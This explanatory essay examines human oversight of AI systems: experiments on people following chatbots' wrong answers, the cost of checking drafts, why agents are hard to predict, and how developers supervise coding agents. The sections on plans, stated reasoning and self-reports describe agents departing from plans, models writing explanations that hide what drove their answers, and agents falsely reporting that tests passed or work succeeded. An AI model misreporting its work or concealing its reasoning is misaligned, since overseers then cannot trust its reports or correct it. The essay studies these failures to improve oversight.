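In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles and followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and reasoning.

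The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm than the 79.8 per cent figure. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and those without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some participants who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Participants also chose when to consult it, and may have done so mostly on puzzles they could not solve. The experimenters infer surrender from the answer a person gives, so someone who thought hard about the chatbot's justification and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. The drop does show automation bias, since people who received wrong output did worse than people who received none.

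If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51 per cent on average, slightly more than people without it. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 100, and did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. This is worrying for anyone who has to decide how much to check, because people who received wrong answers had little sense that they had.

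The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and others as long as they liked. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with the time limit followed it 72.3 per cent of the time and those with no limit followed it 74.6 per cent of the time. Employers can't assume that reviewers given more time will use it to question the AI.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles, while the others solved 30.7 per cent. Payment and feedback also improved unaided work, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent on a single puzzle, so participants who received them still did almost 19 percentage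 points worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. Payment and feedback came together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The analyst is also paid for her work, but she rarely learns within seconds that her estimate was wrong.

A person more or less has to solve the widget puzzle to check its answer, whereas the analyst can check a sales figure in the memo by opening its source. She might therefore be better at catching wrong figures than these participants were at catching wrong answers. But she can only notice the missing subsidy by reasoning about the market herself, which is more like solving the puzzle.

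### When checking pays

It can be reasonable to accept a draft unchecked. Take some made-up numbers for the analyst's memos. Writing the prompt takes her 5 minutes, checking a draft takes 25, and repairing a faulty one takes 40. One draft in five is wrong, and her checks catch 70 per cent of those. She writes the prompt whether she checks or not, so checking adds the 25 minutes plus the occasional repair:

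25 + (0.20 × 0.70 × 40) = 30.6 minutes per draft on average.

In return, the share of memos that go out wrong falls from 20 to 6 per cent. Checking a hundred drafts takes her 3,060 minutes and prevents 14 errors, or about 219 minutes for each error prevented. So checking pays only if an error costs the company more than about 219 minutes of work, or the equivalent in money. (This assumes that her repairs always succeed and that she never "repairs" a sound draft.)

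In general, checking saves time when an uncaught error would waste more than *r* + *c*/(*pd*) minutes, where *c* is the minutes a check takes, *r* is the minutes a repair takes, *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong, and *d* is the share of wrong drafts that the check catches. Changing one or two of these numbers moves the break-even point a long way.

| Situation | Drafts that are wrong | Errors caught | Length of check | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
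|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 70% | 25 minutes | 219 minutes |
| More reliable AI | 5% | 70% | 25 minutes | 754 minutes |
| Analyst who doesn't know the subject | 20% | 30% | 25 minutes | 457 minutes |
| Quick check of the main figures | 20% | 50% | 10 minutes | 140 minutes |

If the memo is background for an informal chat and a mistake would take an hour to fix, she should send it unchecked. Some of the people who told Lee and colleagues that they didn't think critically about trivial tasks were probably choosing sensibly, although Lee and colleagues share Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. If the company will order stock based on the memo, an error could take weeks of work to fix, and she should check thoroughly. For errors that would take between 140 and 415 minutes to fix, the quick check in the last row is the best of the three choices. Above 415 minutes, the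 longer check catches enough extra errors to justify the extra time.

The third row shows that people who are poor at checking have less reason to check. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who doubted their ability to evaluate the AI's output reported less critical thinking. If they would catch few errors, spending more time on checking would do little good, so their response isn't necessarily careless. They might do better to pass the draft to someone who knows the subject.

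The 5 minutes of prompting matter when she decides whether to use AI at all. Prompting, checking and, where necessary, repairing a draft takes her 35.6 minutes on average. If she would need 90 minutes to write an equally accurate memo herself, delegating saves her most of an hour, and if she would need 30, she loses time. This comparison leaves out what she would have learned by writing. That may be reasonable for a memo that won't come up again, but not for one she must defend to the board next week.

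This depends on her knowing how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose that each error takes 400 minutes to deal with later and that she thinks only 5 per cent of drafts are wrong. She would then expect to lose an average of 20 minutes by not checking a draft, and to spend about 32 minutes if she checks it, including time lost to the few errors she would still miss, so she doesn't check. If 20 per cent are in fact wrong, the averages are 80 minutes for an unchecked draft and about 55 for a checked one. Her decision seemed sensible, but it loses about 25 minutes per memo on average.

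She could easily arrive at the figure of 5 per cent by skimming her first hundred drafts. If twenty were wrong and she caught only a quarter of them, she would have seen five. Once she stops checking, she gets no further evidence unless an error causes visible trouble. She also can't assume that experience will correct her. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which concerns students, reports that responsible use did not automatically come with seniority or earlier experience of generative AI, and suggests that these tools may make delegation seem rational.

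People can also overestimate how often AI is wrong. An analyst who remembers the chatbots of 2023 may believe that 20 per cent of drafts are wrong when the true share is 5 per cent, and then waste about 12 minutes on each check. An error rate learned on one kind of work also may not hold for another.

She could get a better estimate by having a colleague who knows the country carefully review twenty similar memos. The colleague should find about four wrong ones if the rate is 20 per cent, and about one if it is 5 per cent. At an hour per memo, the review would take twenty hours. If the rate turns out to be 20 per cent and she starts checking, she would recover that time after just under fifty memos, so the review is worth doing if she writes one memo a week but not if she writes two a year.

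## Why it is hard to foresee what an agent will do

Unlike an analyst checking a finished memo, a programmer who hands a task to an agent has to predict what it will do, because she decides beforehand which files it may change, which commands need her permission and whether she can go to a meeting while it works. This kind of prediction is called projection, the third level of situation awareness.

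### Where the variation comes from

A language model's output varies partly because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

Two runs at temperature zero can still differ, because computers round numbers when adding them and the order of addition affects the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server adds the numbers for a request in a different order when it batches that request with others. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference in rounding can change which one is more probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent.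 In another answer to the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, and the two answers differed from that word on.

Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who conclude that the main cause is changing server load, which changes the batch size. A programmer's agent may therefore take a different path because other people are using the same server. A change in batch size doesn't always change the answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer to one prompt diverged from the usual one at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

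Engineers can remove these numerical differences, but doing so can slow the software. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes results repeatable even with random sampling, provided the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random generator. This mode slows the software by about 34 per cent on average.

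Small changes in wording can also affect whether an agent succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks, such as web research, and on simulated customer service. They reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Some models' success depended substantially on the phrasing, and the newest models were only modestly better. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but real environments change in more ways than the researchers tested.

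An agent's context (everything it has read and written so far in a run) also affects what it does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the same model had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. At temperature zero, the runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a remark about searching for a particular piece of code, and the other with a remark about checking the source code. The first agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and completed the task.

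Finally, providers replace models. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs of Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. Opus 5.5's results were more consistent on one set of tasks and less consistent on another. These differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that an update makes an agent more consistent at every task.

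| Source of variation | Would a deterministic setting remove it? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, with temperature zero or a fixed seed |
| Numerical differences | Yes, if the software also keeps rounding the same in every batch |
| Wording | No, since it repeats a result only for the same words |
| Accumulated context | No, unless the whole history is the same |
| Changing environment | No |
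| Model updates | No, unless the provider keeps the old version available |

### A repeatable agent can still surprise its overseer

Suppose the online shop's agent is deterministic, and the programmer has watched it calculate a hundred refunds, each issued on the day of purchase. The amounts would be the same whether the agent used the exchange rate from the day of purchase or the day of the refund. She could replay any of these refunds and get an identical result, but she still can't tell which rate the agent will use for a purchase made last month.

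Repeatability would still help her. She could rehearse a run on a copy of the shop's data and then repeat it on the real data, as long as nothing had changed in between. She could also replay a bad run to find where it went wrong. But setting the temperature to zero can make an agent less capable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero, although another model did about equally well at both settings.

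Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour from its design. They say people have to observe agents, change the agents' surroundings and interpret what the agents do. The programmer would learn more from one test with an old purchase than from another hundred same-day refunds.

### Eight successes out of eight

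If an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, it will succeed in eight runs in a row 43 per cent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a run. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will complete a 100-step run 37 per cent of the time.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. It also succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, but it would succeed eight times out of eight on 90 per cent of the tasks. An overseer could predict this agent perfectly if she learned to recognise the tenth task, whereas she could never predict which runs would fail if failures were random.

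The pass^k measure distinguishes these two agents. It estimates the probability that an agent would succeed at a task in all of *k* attempts. Researchers run the task *n* times, count the successes, *c*, and calculate what share of all possible selections of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The researchers then average the result over all the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which suits someone who can retry and recognise a good result.)

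The estimate for a single task can be very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. For *k* = 8 the formula gives 1/45, or 2.2 per cent, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent and its runs are independent, that chance is 17 per cent. The formula is correct on average over many such experiments, but a ninth success in this experiment would have raised the estimate to 20 per cent. An average over hundreds of tasks is much more stable.

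The measured values below show how far off the assumption of independence can be when someone applies it to an average across tasks. For the first two rows, Bjarnason and colleagues had agents attempt each software repair ten times, and for the third, Sediqin and colleagues ran each professional task five times.

| Agent | Success in one run | Five out of five, if independent | Five out of five, measured |
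|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 0.03% | 13.8% |

All three agents repeat their successes far more often than the simple arithmetic predicts, because some tasks are reliably easy for them and others reliably hard. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at least once on 24 of 87 tasks, and every time on 12 of those. Its overseer could rely on it for those 12 tasks if she knew which they were.

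The figure of 37 per cent for 100 steps may also be too low. An agent that noticed and repaired half its mistakes would complete about 61 per cent of runs. Mistakes may also cluster. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites evidence that models make more errors when their earlier responses contain errors. If so, many of the mistakes occur in runs that have already gone wrong, and more than 37 per cent of runs contain no mistake.

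### How steady agents were in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. All 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had low consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which makes the next command harder to anticipate, though it matters little to someone who reviews only the result.

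Sediqin and colleagues at the company Centific analysed public runs of five newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 66 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Each agent attempted each task five times. Depending on the agent, between 27 and 42 per cent of tasks had both passes and failures. In 180 cases, an agent passed a task on its first attempt, and in 68 of those it failed at least one of the other four. So a programmer who sees one of these agents succeed at a task once, and expects it always to succeed at that task, would be wrong more than a third of the time.

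These percentages are rough. Sediqin and colleagues could not control the settings used in the public runs. When they measured Sonnet 4.6 themselves on two occasions, 25 per cent of 87 tasks gave mixed results on one occasion and 46 per cent of 50 tasks did on the other, although all 50 were among the 87. They also left out infrastructure failures, such as a crashed test environment, which a user would see as failed runs.

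Longer jobs are probably harder to predict. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that results vary most on complex tasks that involve several applications and least on simple operations in one. On one complex task, an agent got partway through in one run and earned no credit in another. Delegating long jobs like these saves people the most time.

### What people infer from what they have seen

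An overseer also has to predict how an agent will do at tasks she has never given it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such predictions. They showed people whether a model had answered a question correctly, then asked how well they expected it to do on other questions. About 19,000 of these judgements across 79 subject areas showed that people generalise in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

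People stop trusting a weak model with sums when it fails at simple arithmetic. But when a strong model answers a difficult law question, they may trust it with an easy-looking question that it gets wrong. That inference would usually be sound with a human colleague, because people who can do the hard version of a task can normally do the easy one.

The models in that study are now old, and they answered separate questions instead of carrying out tasks. The finding may still apply to agents, since their results also vary from task to task in ways that an overseer can't easily see. An experimenter could test this by showing people several complete runs, pausing a new one, and asking them what the next command will be and what it will change. Comparing their answers with the log would measure projection directly and show whether they predict better than someone who always guesses that the agent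 will do what it did last time.

### The plan

Overseers can consult the plans that many agents write before they start, but agents do not always follow them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with actions in 2,646 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The study drew these from a public collection of 5,851 sessions, keeping those with an identifiable plan and log of tool calls. It classified the steps in each plan and log into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command, and compared their order. On average, 36 per cent of the planned steps did not appear in the log in the planned order, and agents abandoned 28 per cent of the steps altogether.

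The comparison ignores which file an agent worked on, so an agent that planned to edit the currency file but edited the payment screen instead would count as having followed its plan. The typical session also had 59 actions and only six planned steps, and a sequence that long will sometimes contain the planned six by chance. For both reasons, agents may follow their plans less than the figures suggest. But the model that extracted the plans sometimes listed steps that the agent had never proposed. About a fifth of the steps that the researchers checked by hand had this error, which makes agents seem to follow their plans less than they do.

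Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when it had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.74 to 1.35), so departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work. An agent may drop a step because the step turns out to be unnecessary. Some developers treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. They will often be wrong about the details, but a deviation is not in itself a good reason to stop the agent. Some interfaces let developers correct the plan before the run starts, and the plan may be more useful for that than as a forecast.

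### Stated reasoning

Some agents also show their reasoning as they work, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A, and they wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. The experiment shows that written reasoning can mislead, but because it tested models from 2023, it does not show how often current agents' reasoning does so.

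Even when an agent's written reasoning is honest, it may not help people predict what the agent will do. In the two Django runs, the reasoning probably did affect the outcome, since the runs diverged at a phrase within it. But both versions were sensible, and nobody comparing them at that point could have known which agent would fail. Overseers also often have little or no reasoning to read. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, only 11.5 per cent of sessions included any, and the typical entry was 40 characters long.

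### What agents report about themselves

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking a model what it would do, for example if a test kept failing, is a poor way to predict what an agent built on that model will do. A question describes a situation in a few lines and often makes the important point obvious. An agent works through many files and messages in which nobody has marked the important point, can take far more kinds of action, and responds to the results of its earlier steps. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. They concede that this evidence is preliminary and that nobody has settled how far answers and behaviour differ overall.

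An agent can also rate its own confidence after a run. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two qualities of such ratings. Ratings are well calibrated if, for example, an agent succeeds in about 80 per cent of the runs it rates at 80 per cent. They discriminate well if successful runs get higher ratings than failed ones. An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of runs and rates every run at 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which runs to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved in customer service but not in the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

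People also learn what to expect from an agent by reading its reports on earlier runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the final report referred to only about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log of what it did (rank correlation 0.55). The typical report made only four claims, so the measure is coarse. But if the pattern holds, reports are most misleading about the runs that departed furthest from the plan, and a programmer who reads only the reports will come to believe that her agent keeps to its plans.

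Some of the reports agents give are false. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched through the test files and never run a test. Sediqin and colleagues re-graded 97 pieces of work from each of several agents. They found false claims of success in 17 of the 97 for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Sonnet 4.6, although about half of Sonnet's were overstatements that did not involve a concrete defect.

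### What watching an agent can establish

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who has watched an agent in one environment could infer about what it will do when something in that environment changes. They choose assumptions that make prediction easier. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal picture of what causes what, and always chooses the action that this model implies will score best. They also assume that the model is correct about the effects of each action in the original environment, and that the observer knows how the agent scores outcomes.

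In one example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. A works for all 40 of them, and B works for 20. Each treatment works for a third of the other 60 patients. The agent and the observer both have this information. Then all the patients start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure.

Nothing changes for the 40 patients who already had good blood pressure. But nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to A or B once the drug has altered their blood pressure. Depending on its world model, the agent may expect a treatment to work for anywhere from none to all of them. Per hundred patients, that means 40 to 100 for A and 20 to 80 for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice, however many earlier decisions she has watched.

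She could predict the choice if the new condition had already been common. Suppose that 90 patients in a hundred had good blood pressure from the start, and that A worked for 80 of them and B for 40. The agent must then expect between 80 and 90 successes from A and between 40 and 50 from B, so it will choose A. In general, let *q* be the share of earlier cases in which the new condition already held, and *s* the share in which it held and the treatment worked. The agent's expectation for that treatment must lie between *s* and *s* + 1 − *q*. An observer can rule out B if the lowest possible value for A is above the highest possible value for B:

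*s*(A) > *s*(B) + 1 − *q*(B)

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible actions, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the action she can rule out is the dangerous one. They prove that their condition is exact. If no action meets it, there are always two world models that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.

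The limit in this example comes from the observer's ignorance of the agent's world model, not from randomness or mistakes by the agent. For the same reason, an overseer can't learn from a hundred same-day refunds which exchange rate an agent will use for an older purchase. Real agents should be harder to predict than the theory implies, because they make mistakes and may not pursue a single known score. But a real overseer can do more than watch. She can test the agent under the new condition before she relies on it, or write the correct exchange rate into its instructions.

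### Managers also supervise unpredictable people

A sales director can manage her representatives without knowing what they will say to customers tomorrow, because she knows roughly how many deals they will close and how badly a call can go. For someone overseeing an agent, predicting the range of outcomes but not the individual steps may not be enough.

When work is familiar and mistakes are easy to undo, an organisation can get a good idea of what an agent will do by running it many times on typical tasks and seeing how the results are distributed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before these runs begin, which stops people from lowering the standard after they see how the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues would demand more consistency from agents that work alone than from assistants whose output a person reviews,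 because the reviewer can catch errors. The lower requirement for assistants is justified only if the reviewer does catch them, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments people followed most of the wrong answers a chatbot gave them.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If an agent completes five runs without harm, it could still cause harm in as many as 45 per cent of runs, since an agent with that rate would complete five harmless runs about 5 per cent of the time. It takes about 300 harmless runs to be similarly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a week with a 1 per cent error rate would get about 20 wrong each week. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules less often overall.

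The director also knows things about her staff that have no close equivalent for an agent. She can usually infer from a representative's work on one contract how he will handle a similar one. He will probably ask when he is unsure and remember a correction next month. The way he works is also unlikely to change overnight, whereas an agent's behavior can change that quickly if the provider replaces the model behind it. Representatives also tend to make different mistakes from one another, but a thousand runs of one agent may all repeat the same mistake, such as using the wrong exchange rate.

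Besides trying to predict what a representative will do, managers set spending limits and require a second signature on large payments, so that a representative who behaves unexpectedly can do only so much damage. The shop can likewise prevent its agent from sending a refund above a fixed amount. The programmer then knows the largest refund the agent can send without having to predict how it works. But a refund limit won't help her when the agent asks for permission to run a command, because she then has to judge what that command will do.

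## Following a running agent and stepping in

The shop's programmer could watch her agent as it runs and stop it when it goes wrong, but few developers seem to do this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day, in July and August 2025. Most said they never went to look at an agent's reasoning while it ran. They put their effort into preparing the run and reviewing the result.

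### Before, during and after a run

Some developers set limits before they gave the agent a task. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of instructions that explained the project to it. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to the developers' reliance on prompts instead of standing instructions.

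Developers then planned the work with the agent. They asked it for a draft plan, then questioned and revised it. One sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code as an example for the agent. They also split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone for long, because it might make an important technical decision early on, forget it, and make a conflicting one hours later.

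The hard part of planning was knowing how much to spell out. One participant described a trip from X to Y with a break at T. Given that description, an agent writes code that always stops at T, whereas an experienced programmer would make the length of the break adjustable. The shop's programmer had a similar problem with the refund date. Planning would have helped her if the draft had mentioned which day's exchange rate the agent would use, or if she had thought to ask.

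When developers did look at a running agent, they usually only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One developer had found that an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers rarely watched because they delegated small tasks, which an agent finishes quickly. If so, people may behave differently with agents that work for hours, and the researchers call for studies of longer tasks.

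The interviews dealt mostly with review after the run. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code behaved. Another let the agent work freely on prototypes. Reviewing took longer than developers expected, partly because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so they had to reread everything. One developer who wanted to change just a font size first spent quite some time understanding the code.

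These are self-reports, and 12 of the 17 people worked at the same company as the researchers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of 203 developers and found that the freedom they gave agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work. Respondents stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A developer can recognise such problems by comparing the agent's work with her request. The refund date is harder to catch, because the programmer never asked for either date.

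### Four shortcuts and where they fail

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers use in review, and defend them as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. This defence is fair, since a full check is often more trouble than the errors it would prevent, but each shortcut misses particular kinds of error.

Some developers treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent did. One said they looked at the plan and didn't care what happened between it and the result. Relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from it, as agents often did in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. It also fails when the agent follows a plan that leaves out the decision that matters.

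Many developers accept code that passes its tests, but this check is only as reliable as the tests. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. The shop's refund code passed all its tests and was still wrong. If the agent writes both the tests and the code, it may build the same wrong assumption into both.

Developers also skim the list of changed files, the names and inputs of functions, or the agent's summary, and stop at anything odd. Skimming can reveal an unneeded function but is much less likely to reveal a missing one. One participant compared the agent's changes with its stated reasons and was satisfied when they matched. The same comparison would find no mismatch in the refund code, because the agent's comment defends the rate it used.

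Finally, developers trust the agent when they don't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But if they learned from similar code and tend to make the same mistakes, both could be wrong close to 10 per cent of the time.

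Combining shortcuts doesn't necessarily help. The refund code would pass all four, because the plan doesn't mention the date, the tests don't cover it, the line reads well, and a second agent might well choose the same rate. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ten of the 12 developers they interviewed rarely read an agent's code line by line and inspected it only when the results were wrong. A developer with that habit would look at the refund code only after a customer complained.

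### Workload and understanding

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared working alongside an AI tool with handing work to an agent. The researchers recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with the agent OpenHands, in random order, on the same type of problem. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had not solved on their own.

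Participants solved 60 per cent of the problems correctly with the agent and 25 per cent with Copilot. Correct solutions took an average of 12.5 minutes of the participant's time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Participants also reported significantly less mental effort with the agent, and one compared the experience to autopilot.

The time saving is less certain than the gain in correctness. It was calculated only from correct solutions, about 12 with the agent and five with Copilot, and the two sets of problems differed because nobody solved the data-analysis problems with Copilot. For the agent, the researchers counted only the time between its last action before the user replied and its first action afterward, so they left out any time participants spent watching it work. Including the agent's working time raises the total to 27.9 minutes, slightly more than with Copilot.

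Eleven of the 20 participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not test participants' understanding. One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand what had changed, which fits the older research on learning by doing. Another had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why.

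Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, tested how well people understood an agent's code, but with only four software engineers. Each used an agent called Cline to write a script that searched a folder of Excel files and copied data from one of them. The engineers concentrated while they planned the work with Cline. Once it began writing and running code, it produced more text than they wanted to read, and two of them looked around the room until it finished. Afterwards, they answered questions about the code without being able to look back at it. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

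Recalling the number of functions is a poor test of understanding, since someone can forget it and still know how the script works. Failing to explain the first function is more worrying, especially minutes after accepting the script. But the experiment had no comparison group of engineers who wrote the script themselves, so it does not show how much delegation reduced understanding. The participants also had little reason to read the code if the spreadsheet looked right. The one engineer who noticed inconsistencies in the output went back and corrected the agent's instructions.

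Supervising an agent can be demanding even when it reduces effort during a run. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents had lightened their workload, yet many still found supervising them mentally demanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) studied people reading code and found that AI assistance increased their workload, whatever their experience. It attributes the increase to their having to manage the AI and compare its explanations with their own, in addition to understanding the code. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because they compared two AI tools on problems that also involved writing, setting up and running code. An agent can take over that work, but it leaves the programmer with more code to read that she did not write.

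In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how effort changes over several tasks. Their 60 participants worked on three Python tasks under different conditions: without AI, with suggestions as they typed, with a chat window, or with structured prompts. All the AI conditions used the same model. AI help reduced workload and improved speed and correctness, but stress and fatigue rose from task to task. The researchers combined signs such as failed runs, pauses and switching between windows into an index of "verification load", which partly accounted for the rise.

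The tools in that experiment could not use other programs or draw on a larger codebase, so the results are better evidence about coding assistants than about agents. A pause can also mean that someone is checking carefully, is stuck, or has stopped thinking about the task. If the result still applies to agents, the programmer will be more tired reviewing her fifth run of the day than her first, even if each run felt easy. A single 40-minute session is too short to show this.

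Developers may also spend a larger share of their time checking code without doing more checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that their work had shifted from creating code towards verifying it. It did not find that they reviewed more code, so they may just have been writing less.

### Do experienced users supervise better or pay less attention?

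Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose as well. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and more experienced users about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

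Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the figures might also describe people who have mostly stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes them less favorably, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often as new users, but still didn't interrupt 91 of every 100 turns. This isn't necessarily careless, since the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds and many turns presumably went well.

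If experienced users' turns are twice as long and they interrupt just as often per minute, the share of turns they interrupt would rise from 5 to almost 10 per cent without any improvement in monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users can correct the agent when it asks for permission, and such corrections may not count as interruptions. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, because those who disliked working this way would have left.

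The reasons for interrupting partly support both readings. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which requires some idea of what it is doing. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user could notice a stuck agent without following its work. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic did not report the reasons separately for new and experienced users.

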